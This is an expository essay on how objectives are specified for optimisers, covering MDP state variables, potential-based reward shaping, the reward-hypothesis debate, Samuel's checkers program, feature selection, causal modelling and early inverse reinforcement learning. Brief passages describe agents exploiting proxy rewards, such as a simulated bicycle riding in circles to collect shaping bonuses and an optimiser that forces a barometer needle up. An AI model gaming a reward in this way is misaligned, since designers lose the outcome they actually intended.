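With a pit reward of +5, all ten agents also learned to go to the pit, but this time they were wrong, because going to the pit is worth about 4.0 from the start and going to the goal is still worth 6.38. The pit is closer, and falling into it ends the episode, so the agents rarely got far enough to learn about the goal. They needed better exploration rather than a different reward. Jueng admits first misreading this result as reward hacking. Both groups walked into pits, so Jueng could tell them apart only by computing the optimal policy, which is easy for 20 cells and usually impossible for a large problem.

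### Testing whether the state has the right variables

The "Markov" in the name, after the mathematician Andrei Markov, refers to a condition on the state. The probabilities of the next state and reward must depend only on the current state and action:

**P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)**

A designer can test the choice of variables by checking whether knowing the past would improve a prediction made from the current state. If it would, the state lacks a variable. A car's position alone fails this test, because its previous position helps show how fast it is moving and therefore where it will be next. Adding speed to the state makes the previous position much less useful for prediction.

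*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a 1999 paper discussed below, gives the example of a grid where the agent must collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state must therefore record both the agent's position and which flags it has collected.

A corridor of three cells shows why. The agent starts in the middle, a flag lies in the left cell, and the goal is in the right cell. Reaching the goal ends the run and gives a reward of 10 if the agent has the flag and 0 otherwise. The best plan is to go left, come back and continue right. With γ = 0.95, the discounted reward is 10 × 0.95² = 9.03.

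If the state consists only of the agent's position, no policy can express this plan. The agent visits the middle cell twice and needs to do something different each time, but a policy applies the same rule whenever the state is the same. Always going left from that cell keeps the agent moving back and forth forever, and always going right skips the flag. Choosing at random does a little better, and the best random policy goes left about 76% of the time and earns 5.24 on average. More training can't raise that average, but adding one variable to the state, whether the agent has the flag, makes the full 9.03 possible.

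A state that includes the entire history always passes the test, but each added variable multiplies the number of states. On a grid of 25 cells, adding a count of flags from zero to four gives 125 states, and recording every past move soon gives more states than an agent could ever visit. The designer therefore has to include the variables that matter and leave out most of the others.

### Rewarding progress

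In Jueng's grid, an agent moving at random will sometimes reach the goal. In a larger problem that may almost never happen, and the agent then has nothing to learn from. So designers often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the target was 1,000 metres away, and they used one neural network for balance and another for steering. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting rewards while approaching the goal and losing nothing while moving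 away.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a line, followed by a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step forward along the line adds a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent can repeat this forever and its total reward grows without limit, so going to the goal for 100 is no longer optimal. With γ = 0.95, endless back-and-forth would be worth only about 10.8 and going to the goal would be better, so whether the bonus does harm depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards.

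Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as a higher number for being closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then adds the following to the ordinary reward:

**F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

Suppose the four positions in Klassen's example have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. With no discounting, a step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings a penalty of 3. Going forward and back therefore earns no bonus in total, and the agent receives only the ordinary penalty of 2 for the two steps. If the goal also has a potential of 9, the total bonus is 9 on every route from the first position to the goal, however long the route is.

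The same thing happens in general because the terms cancel. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes −Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂), multiplied by γ because it comes one step later, which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. Each later potential cancels in the same way:

**F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀)**

This holds when the run ends in a state with zero potential, or when it continues forever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials. The total depends on where the agent starts but not on its actions. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the best policy remains the best and the ranking of the others doesn't change. The full ranking matters because learning often stops short of the optimum.

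Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the transitions and rewards, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of bonus will preserve the optimal policy. Randløv and Alstrøm's bonus was of another kind, because it rewarded every move toward the goal without penalizing moves away, which no potential-based bonus can do.

The ideal potential would be V\* itself. In Jueng's grid with a pit reward of +5, an agent next to the pit and five steps from the goal would receive 5 − 7.77 = −2.77 for stepping into the pit and exactly 0 for stepping towards the goal, so the immediate reward would be enough to identify the right move. A designer who knew V\* would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. On a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the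 number of steps left.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping leads to the same learning updates as starting the agent's Q-values at the potential, so the bonus acts as a first guess. A good guess could help the agents that went to the +5 pit, because they had failed to find the optimum, but not the agents that went to the +20 pit, because they had already found it.

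### One number for every goal

Shaping changes how quickly an agent learns a goal, but researchers disagree about whether a reward can express the goal in the first place. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that if one also accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

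In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup made the related claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They acknowledged that systems often have several objectives, but held that these can be weighted and combined into a single number. They also preferred one general method over specialised ones, because solving the general problem solves the special cases too.

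Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a list of rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. A list also makes it easier to change plans. If a taxi company starts to value punctuality more, an agent that has learned about punctuality and energy use separately can adjust almost at once, while one that has learned only their total has to learn again.

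They also argue from biology. Evolution may select for reproduction alone, but animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and company. Salt alone, which Dantzig had to limit by hand, has several signals, including ones from taste receptors and from detectors in the blood. This is good evidence that evolution produced systems with many objectives, but weaker evidence that a single reward could not have produced the same behaviour. The mathematical objections are more decisive.

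### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Suppose the taxi company scores three driving policies from 0 to 10 on safety and on punctuality. Never leaving the garage scores (10, 0), driving recklessly scores (0, 10), and driving moderately scores (4, 4). All three policies are Pareto optimal, but the company prefers the moderate one because a taxi that follows either of the others is useless.

A weighted sum gives weight w to safety and 1 − w to punctuality, with w between 0 and 1. The parked taxi scores 10w, the reckless one 10(1 − w), and the moderate one 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Since w and 1 − w add to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so for any w, either the parked taxi or the reckless one scores at least 5 and beats the moderate one.

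Other rules can choose it:

| Rule | Parked (10, 0) | Reckless (0, 10) | Moderate (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | parked or reckless |
| Weights of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on punctuality | 7 | 3 | 4 | parked |
| The lower of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 4 | moderate |
| Punctuality, if safety is at least 3 | 0 | not allowed | 4 | moderate |
| Safety first, punctuality only to break ties | 10, then 0 | 0, then 10 | 4, then 4 | parked |

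Strict priorities fail because the first criterion decides everything unless options tie on it. Putting punctuality first would mean choosing the reckless taxi instead. Priorities work if the first criterion only has to reach a level that is good enough. For example, a system could raise safety to 3, then improve punctuality as much as possible. This applies Simon's aspiration level to safety and maximisation to punctuality.

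The moderate taxi, at (4, 4), loses under the weighted sum because a mixed fleet does better on both criteria. If the company leaves half its taxis in the garage and drives the other half recklessly, the fleet averages (5, 5). A weighted sum scores a fleet by these averages, so it can't rank the moderate taxi above the mixture. The other rules have the same problem if the company applies them to averages, because the mixture's lower score is 5 and the moderate taxi's is 4. To get the moderate taxi, the company has to apply its rule to each taxi separately or rule out mixtures.

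Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Maximising the lowest total reward, limiting one total while maximising another, and putting the rewards in strict order of priority all fail this condition, except in trivial cases such as two rewards that always agree.

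The result depends on requiring a complete ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate also show that some reward can always make a single chosen policy optimal, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. For instance, the designer could give the agent a reward of 1 for every action that matches the policy, but the designer would already need to have the policy to do this. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter test because training rarely finds the exact optimum in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

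### Goals that depend on the past, on luck or on what is possible

Some goals are hard to express as a single reward even without competing criteria. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who tries to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward that depends only on the current step. In one example, she wants Bob to always move in the same direction on a grid, and any of the four directions (left, right, up or down) is acceptable.

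Suppose that Bob can start in any cell and that some reward makes all four policies optimal. Then, by Bellman's equation, all four moves must be optimal in every cell, so a path that turns at every step is optimal as well. A reward based on position therefore cannot make the four straight policies optimal without making the crooked ones optimal too. As in the corridor problem, this is impossible because position does not record which way Bob was going. If the state included his last move, Alice could penalize him for every turn.

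Abel and colleagues also showed how to check whether a suitable reward exists by solving a linear program, the kind of problem Dantzig solved. The decision variables are the rewards in each state. A policy's expected return is the sum of these rewards, weighted by how often and how soon the policy visits each state. The constraints require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and those returns to exceed, by some margin, the return of every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. The program maximizes this margin. If the largest margin is above zero, the solution is a reward that expresses the task, and otherwise no such reward exists.

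They used this method on randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The failures are therefore not confined to a few contrived puzzles, but the experiment doesn't measure how often they affect goals that people have, since few people want a random set of policies.

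Attitudes to risk pose a similar problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An agent that maximizes expected return takes the gamble, because it averages 5.5. The standard remedy in expected-utility theory is a utility that rises more slowly as the amount grows, so that 11 counts for less than twice as much as 5. Skalse and Abate proved that changing the reward function cannot reshape the return in this way if γ is at least 0.5 and the reward has to work for every possible sequence of steps. Any new reward function that ranks all sequences in the same order as the original can change only the return's zero point and unit.

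In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its goal penalizes variance heavily enough, it should choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, which is worse if the goal subtracts more than 2 from the average for each unit of variance. But the agent can't choose the opposite if its state leaves out the first reward. Once the designer adds the first reward to the state, an ordinary reward can make choosing the opposite optimal.

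A harder case is an instruction such as "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent doesn't have to return, so its actions may not show whether it obeyed. Obedience depends on which moves the environment allows. Skalse and Abate show that a designer can write a suitable reward for any one environment, in effect by listing the states with no way back and penalising them. But no single reward works in every environment, and making the list takes the detailed knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

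### When one reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which preferences the reward hypothesis fits, rather than accepting or rejecting it. They start with preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, and require them to satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. These axioms already give every history a utility, and a designer can define the reward for each step as how much it changes the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the total change in utility, but each one may depend on everything that came before.

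For the reward to depend only on the current step, a fifth axiom is necessary. Take any step t and two possible continuations, A and B. Putting t in front of both may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone:

**u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]**

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r with

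**u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)**

This is the formula for the return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Since γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, a first step can weaken or erase a preference but never reverse it. Alice's goal of keeping to one direction breaks this rule, because she wants Bob to continue right if he entered a cell by moving right, but up if he entered the same cell by moving up.

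Two of the objections, Alice's goal and the agent that dislikes variation, violate the theorem's fifth axiom, and a larger state can repair both. Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably say that the problem was the choice of variables. Critics can just as reasonably reply that a state that large may require more memory than any agent has.

A limit on an average is different because it violates independence, one of the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-step example, and it also happens with the taxis. Suppose the company wants as much punctuality as possible while keeping the fleet's average safety at 3 or more. It then prefers a fleet of moderate taxis to a fleet of reckless ones, because the reckless fleet falls below the limit. If half of each fleet stays in the garage, the first fleet averages 7 for safety and 2 for punctuality, and the second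 averages 5 for both. Both fleets now meet the limit, so the company prefers the second, which is more punctual. Mixing the same third option into both fleets has reversed the preference. Adding variables to the state can't fix this, because the company's view of a reckless trip depends on what the other taxis are doing.

The more binding one takes independence to be, the more this counts against the company rather than the hypothesis. Allais's lotteries had already put in doubt whether independence is binding. The company could also reconsider its rule, because passengers care about the safety of their own trip, and averaging lets parked taxis make up for reckless ones. If the company instead sets a minimum for each trip, it can use a single reward with a large penalty for any trip whose safety falls below 3, provided the state records how safe the trip has been so far. But the agent will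 still accept a small enough chance of incurring the penalty.

If the company does want to limit an average, it can keep safety and punctuality as separate rewards and use an algorithm designed for constraints. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for constraints and for strict priorities, so developers can use reinforcement learning for such goals even when no single reward expresses them.

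## From 1959: programs that choose their own variables

In the corridor problem, adding one variable made the best plan possible, but a designer had to notice that it was missing. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that did part of this job itself. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, listed many features of a checkers position that might matter, and the program chose which to use and how much weight to give each.

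### How the checkers program picked its terms

The program could rarely follow a game to its end, so it looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score. It assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply with the lowest score for the program, and picked its own move accordingly. The score was a weighted sum:

**score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆**

Each t is what Samuel called a term and researchers now call a feature, an input variable that a system uses to predict or evaluate something. One term compared how many squares each side could move to, and another compared how many kings each side had in the centre. There were 38 terms, with 16 active at any time and 22 in reserve. Since there are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 terms from 38, the program couldn't try them all.

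Samuel didn't give the program the correct score of a position either. He used its own look-ahead as the standard, because a score is more reliable when it takes several further moves into account. On each turn, the program compared the score it had recorded on its previous turn with a new score it got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, and the terms that had favoured the program needed more weight.

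For each term, the program kept a correlation C between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of the later change in score:

**C ← C + (s − C)/N**

Here s is +1 if the term pointed in the direction of the change and −1 if it pointed the other way. N is 16 for a new term and rises in steps to 256. A new term starts with C = 0, so one correct indication raises C to only 1/16, or about 0.06. Without this precaution, a single lucky move would have given the term a perfect correlation of 1. The program gave larger weights to terms with stronger correlations and reversed the sign of a term's weight if its correlation turned negative.

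After every move, the program put a mark against the active term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. The program therefore replaced a term about every eight moves. With 22 terms in reserve, a rejected term became active again after about 22 × 8 = 176 moves.

The program could not change the term for piece advantage. Samuel fixed it by hand, counting three for a king and two for an ordinary piece, and called it "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed its sign, the program would have become better and better at give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

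If Samuel had let the program adjust the weight of piece advantage, it could have learned a useless way to score positions. The program adjusted its terms so that current scores agreed with later ones, and a score that only counted the squares on the board would agree perfectly, because that number never changes. Samuel pointed out this flaw in a footnote and relied on the fixed piece-advantage term to prevent it. Piece advantage was itself a proxy, since a player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

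### Twenty-eight games

To test the method, Samuel had two versions of the program play each other. Alpha began with 16 arbitrary terms, all with equal weights, and adjusted its scoring after every move. Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game and copied Alpha's whenever Alpha won. After Beta won about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck in a local optimum.

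| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes of leading term | Terms involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 | 10 |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 | 5 |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 | 3 |

Alpha won 16 games and lost 12, but this is a poor measure of progress because Beta copied Alpha's improvements. Alpha lost most of the last seven games, yet the program was then approaching the level of "a better-than-average player". A little earlier, some fairly good amateurs had found it "tricky but beatable". These are opinions from a few people. Samuel described the learning as surprisingly fast but erratic. At least 20 terms held the top position at some point, and two returned to it with their signs reversed.

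He traced the instability to several defects. When the score rose because the opponent had blundered, the program credited its own terms, so he made it change fewer weights after a rise than after a fall. New terms became dominant on too little evidence, so he slowed replacement to one term every 32 moves. The program also ignored small changes in score, so a position just before a spectacular move got credit that should have gone to the earlier positions that prepared for it. He let each comparison reach further back until the change was large enough to count. Finally, he required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it, because a single win might be luck.

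In the first 28 games after these changes, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Its choice of terms was also much more stable. Samuel cautioned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha during part of the second series.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel wrote that this kind of learning had soon reached a plateau, which he blamed on the "man-generated list" of terms. He had consulted some of the world's best players, but they couldn't put most of their knowledge into words, let alone words a programmer could use. He had made no progress in getting the program to invent terms.

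Five terms from the list were too few, but going from 10 to 15 barely helped, and going beyond 20 did not help at all. Many weak terms could even outweigh a strong one. Samuel replayed the six worst moves from a series of games that the program had played with 15 terms. None improved with 20 terms, but two did with 10. Six moves are a tiny sample, and he acknowledged that the smaller set might have led to worse mistakes elsewhere.

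### Filters, wrappers and penalties

Later researchers had far more variables to choose from. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes fields such as text processing and gene expression, where datasets contained tens or hundreds of thousands of variables. It gives three reasons to select among them: to predict better, to predict faster and more cheaply, and to understand the process behind the data. One drug-discovery dataset from that period had 100,000 features and only 800 training examples. If each useless feature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking strongly related to the target, about 100 of them will.

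A filter scores each feature separately, often by its correlation with the target, and keeps those with the highest scores. This takes little computation, since 38 features need only 38 scores. Samuel's tally worked similarly, but it updated the scores during play.

A wrapper evaluates a whole set of features by training a model on it and testing the model on examples held back from training. One version, forward selection, starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that helps most. Choosing 16 features from 38 this way means training 38 models for the first choice, 37 for the second and so on, 488 in total. Backward elimination starts with all 38 and repeatedly removes the least useful, which means training 605 models to get down to 16. Both require far fewer models than trying all 22 billion possible sets of 16, but neither is guaranteed to find the best one. The score on the held-back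 examples is also a proxy. After hundreds of comparisons, the winning set may have scored highest partly by luck, so a careful researcher saves other examples for a final test.

A third approach selects features while training the model. The best-known example is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It predicts the target with a weighted sum of features and adds a penalty for the size of the weights:

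**minimise (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|**

Here n is the number of examples, yᵢ is the target in example i, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in that example, βⱼ is the feature's weight, and β₀ is a constant. The first part measures the prediction error. The second part adds a penalty for every weight, scaled by λ, which the researcher usually chooses by testing several values on held-back examples.

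The penalty removes features because it can make a weight exactly zero. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and one of them would have a weight of c without the penalty. Its part of the objective is then ½(β − c)² + λ|β|, apart from a constant. If c is positive, raising β slightly above zero reduces the error by about c per unit of weight and increases the penalty by λ per unit, so it lowers the objective only if c is greater than λ. With λ = 0.2, a feature with c = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.3, and one with c = 0.1 gets zero. A penalty of ½λβ² would keep both features, with weights of about 0.42 and 0.08, because it barely increases when a weight first moves away from zero.

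The lasso's choice can be arbitrary when features overlap. Samuel had included an exact copy of one term under another name to test how much the timing of a term's introduction mattered. Given two such copies, the lasso applies the same penalty whether one has a weight of 0.3 or they split that weight between them. A feature with zero weight may therefore be just as informative as one that the lasso kept.

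### Two switches and a light

Suppose a hallway has a switch at each end, and the light is on when the switches are in different positions. Logicians call this relationship "exclusive or":

| Switch A | Switch B | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | off |

If all four cases are equally common, the light is on half the time whichever position switch A is in, and the same is true of switch B. Each switch has zero correlation with the light, although together they determine it completely. A filter that scores features one at a time would drop both. Adding either switch first would not improve the model in forward selection, and the lasso would give both a weight of zero. Backward elimination can keep the pair, but only if its model can represent combinations. A weighted sum can't, because moving switch A to 1 turns the light on when switch B is in one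 position and off when it is in the other.

LMU's course *Introduction to Machine Learning* gives less extreme examples, following Guyon and Elisseeff. A feature whose values overlap completely between two classes can still help separate them when combined with another feature. Features that seem redundant can also be worth keeping together. For instance, averaging the readings of two thermometers with independent errors of the same typical size halves the error variance.

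Samuel's combined terms were a partial answer. For two simple terms A and B, he could add four more: "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A", and "neither". Each equals 1 when its description is true and 0 otherwise. In the hallway, "A and not B" plus "B and not A" gives the state of the light exactly. Each of these two has a correlation of about 0.58 with the light, so even a filter would keep them.

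Combined terms proved useful in checkers. After 42 games of the second series, four of the five terms with the highest correlations were combined. But pairing all 27 simple terms would have required 1,404 combined terms, and covering every group of three another 23,400. The program used only a few at a time.

By 1967 Samuel had a more general method, the signature table. It divides the terms into small groups and stores a separate score for every combination of values within a group. Five terms with three possible values each need 3⁵ = 243 entries. The program filled in the tables from records of expert games by comparing the combinations that followed the experts' moves with those that would have followed the other available moves.

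After about 184,000 moves, the program rated the expert's move above roughly 74% of the alternatives when it used the tables, compared with 63% when it used a weighted sum. Both methods used the same 27 terms, so the earlier plateau was partly due to adding the terms together. The tables' performance eventually levelled off too, and the program still couldn't outplay the best humans.

### Relevance and the Markov blanket

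The hallway shows that a feature's relevance depends on which other features are available. Let Y be the target, X a feature and S all the other features. X is strongly relevant if removing it from the full set loses information about Y:

**P(Y | X, S) ≠ P(Y | S)**

X is weakly relevant if it adds no information to the full set but adds some to a smaller set. If it adds nothing to any set, it is irrelevant. Both switches are strongly relevant to the light. Adding a sensor that always reports the position of switch A makes switch A and the sensor weakly relevant, because a predictor needs only one of them.

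A Markov blanket of Y is a set of features M that makes all the others unnecessary:

**P(Y | M, all other features) = P(Y | M)**

This resembles the test for a state in a Markov decision process, except that the other features take the place of the past. Researchers usually want the smallest such set. Under standard assumptions about how causes produce the data, this set consists of the direct causes of Y, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

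A made-up example shows why a variable's Markov blanket includes the other causes of its effects. Suppose 10% of patients have a lung disease and 20% have a cold, independently of each other. Both conditions always cause a cough, and nothing else does. On its own, having a cold doesn't change the probability of having the lung disease. Among patients with a cough, 0.10/0.28, or about 36%, have the disease, but this rises to 100% for those without a cold and falls to 10% for those with one. The cold is therefore in the disease's Markov blanket, although a filter that tests variables one at a time would drop it.

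Finding a blanket from data is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Thirty such features have more than a billion combinations, so practical algorithms rely on simplifying assumptions. The result also depends on the list of candidate features, as it did for Samuel.

### A good predictor can be a bad lever

The cough is in the blanket because it helps to predict the disease, but suppressing it with cough syrup won't cure the patient. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) distinguishes between predicting an outcome from observed values, usually written P(Y | X = x), and working out what the outcome would be after an intervention, usually written P(Y | do(X = x)).

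Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give the example of a barometer. Low air pressure causes a low reading, but raising the reading does not raise the pressure. Suppose pressure is low on 20% of days, and storms occur on 70% of those days and 5% of the others, or 18% of all days. With an accurate barometer, the chance of a storm is 5% when the reading isn't low. If someone forces the needle up every day, storms will still occur on 18% of days. An optimiser that can move the needle and minimises the predicted chance of a storm will force it up every day, and its model will wrongly predict a 5% chance of storms.

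A feature can also stop predicting well when the setting changes. Cho gives the example of a system that looks for birds in photographs. A horizontal branch is a useful clue in a forest, especially when leaves hide part of the bird, but it may fail elsewhere. Similarly, a fox's colour varies between the Arctic and places further south, while its shape stays much the same.

One remedy is to train on examples from several environments and look for features that predict the target without revealing which environment an example came from. This method would keep shape and discard colour. It needs varied environments, and it can reduce accuracy in a familiar one. For example, a system that will only see forest photographs is more accurate if it uses the branch.

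### Choosing variables for a causal model

A causal model describes the effects of interventions with structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. The choice of variables is partly subjective. After a traffic accident, an engineer may blame the road's design, an educator may blame poor driver training, and a sociologist may blame the nearby pub where the driver got drunk. All three can be right, but an optimiser whose only decision variables describe the road cannot select better training.

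Some choices of variables are still worse than others. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. A model with variables only for who threw and whether the bottle broke can't distinguish the two throws. To identify Suzy's throw as the cause, the model also needs variables for whose rock hit the bottle.

A variable may also have too few values. Suppose a stuck door opens only after a hard push. A variable with two values, "hard push" and "no hard push", is enough to predict whether the door opens. If any push also sets off an alarm, the variable needs three values to predict both outcomes, because "no hard push" covers a gentle push, which triggers the alarm, and no push, which doesn't.

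Variables should also be logically independent, so that changing one doesn't contradict another. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" are not independent, because she can't do the second without the first.

Combining events from different times can make the equations contradictory. In another example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a careless camper goes camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he starts a fire. Let C be 1 if he goes camping and F be 1 if there is a fire at any time. The equations are then C = 1 − F and F = C, which no values of 0 and 1 can satisfy. Separate variables for the two months solve the problem:

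**C = 1 − F_May**

**F_June = C × (1 − F_May)**

All these faults prevent a model from representing some intervention or make it predict the wrong result, so critics can point to a definite error. But many sets of variables may pass such tests. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding more variables to see whether the answer changes. If a causal claim stops changing at some point, that is a strong reason to accept the model at that point.

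Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that adding variables to a causal model can switch an event between being a cause and not being one infinitely often, even if every addition preserves the relationships among the existing variables. If the model also ranks situations by how normal they are and meets certain conditions, an extra variable can still turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can turn it back.

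The ranking introduces another judgement, because what people consider normal depends on moral views and workplace rules as well as statistics. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking. Halpern considers the existing rules of thumb for choosing variables far from definitive, and says the choice may depend on which variables the modeller is aware of. Cho expects researchers to defend what they include and omit. Even the statement that smoking causes lung cancer omits the farmer's decision to grow tobacco.

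Much of this disagreement is about which event to call the cause. An optimiser mainly needs to predict the effects of its actions, and experiments can often check those predictions. But experiments can't determine which possible actions and effects to include in the model.

### Features learned from raw input

Samuel wanted a program that could generate its own terms. Neural networks do this with hidden units, which calculate intermediate quantities between the input and the output. Two hidden units are enough for the hallway light:

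**h₁ = max(0, A − B)**

**h₂ = max(0, B − A)**

**light = h₁ + h₂**

The first unit equals 1 only when switch A is at 1 and switch B is at 0, so it matches Samuel's "A and not B". The second is "B and not A". Nobody has to list these combinations, because training can adjust the units' weights to reduce the prediction error.

The AI company DeepMind applied this approach to Atari video games, testing it on seven games in 2013 and 49 in 2015. Its network received images of the screen and used a form of Q-learning to estimate the value of each joystick action. The 2015 test used the same network design and settings for every game. The researchers did not supply game-specific features such as the distance between a ball and a paddle.

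The researchers still made several decisions about the input. They shrank each image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the network four recent images at a time, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Some Atari objects appear only in alternate frames, so they also merged each frame with the one before it.

People also set the objective. The agent's reward was the change in the game's score, but the researchers reduced every gain to +1 and every loss to −1 so that the same settings would work across games. A target worth 100 points therefore counted no more than one worth 10. Better features also couldn't make up for a lack of reward. The 2015 agent scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player needs a long series of correct moves to earn the first points.

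Learned features are also harder to inspect. Samuel could print his program's leading terms and see that control of the centre by kings was near the top. A network's hidden units aren't labelled, so it is harder to tell whether a bird detector relies on the bird's beak or the branch it is sitting on.

In 2025–26, developers rarely choose features by hand for images, sound or text. Feature selection remains common for tables such as hospital and loan records, and the widely used Python library scikit-learn includes filters, wrappers and the lasso. Some newer networks need less preparation. TabPFN, which its developers described in *Nature* in January 2025, learned from millions of artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns without further training.

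These methods work only with the columns they receive. If a hospital never records which patients live alone, none of them can discover that living alone affects recovery. A person or, more recently, a language model has to suggest collecting that information.

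## From 2000: working out the objective from human behaviour

Samuel's checkers program chose the terms in its scoring formula, but Samuel still had to tell it that pieces were worth having. For many tasks, nobody can write such an instruction well. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) contrasts these tasks with chess, where a designer can give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Driving has no such scoring rule. A good driver trades speed against safety and comfort, usually without being able to say how much each is worth.

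The driver can still show what good driving looks like. Around 2000, researchers therefore reversed reinforcement learning, starting with behaviour and looking for the reward it maximises. Copying the behaviour is often not enough. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out that repeating an expert's path along a highway would not work, because the traffic is different each time. A reward can score situations that the expert never met.

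### Finding a reward that fits

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a Markov decision process that has no reward function and a policy π that somebody follows. The problem is to find a reward that makes π optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, Bellman's equation gives a test, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives for students:

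**Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a**

Here V(s′) is the expected return from s′ for someone who follows π. The test requires that no other action lead, on average, to a better next state. Each V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the conditions are linear in the rewards, and a linear program can search for rewards that meet them.

Suppose a person in a corridor of three cells always walks right, and stays in the right-hand cell after reaching it. With γ = 0.9, the conditions reduce to two:

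**right ≥ middle**

**left ≤ 0.1 × middle + 0.9 × right**

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the left, middle and right cells meet both conditions. So do −10, 0 and 0, which describe someone who wants to avoid the left cell and doesn't care about the right one. Rewards of 0, 0 and 0 also meet them, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Such a reward is consistent with any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict what the person will do.

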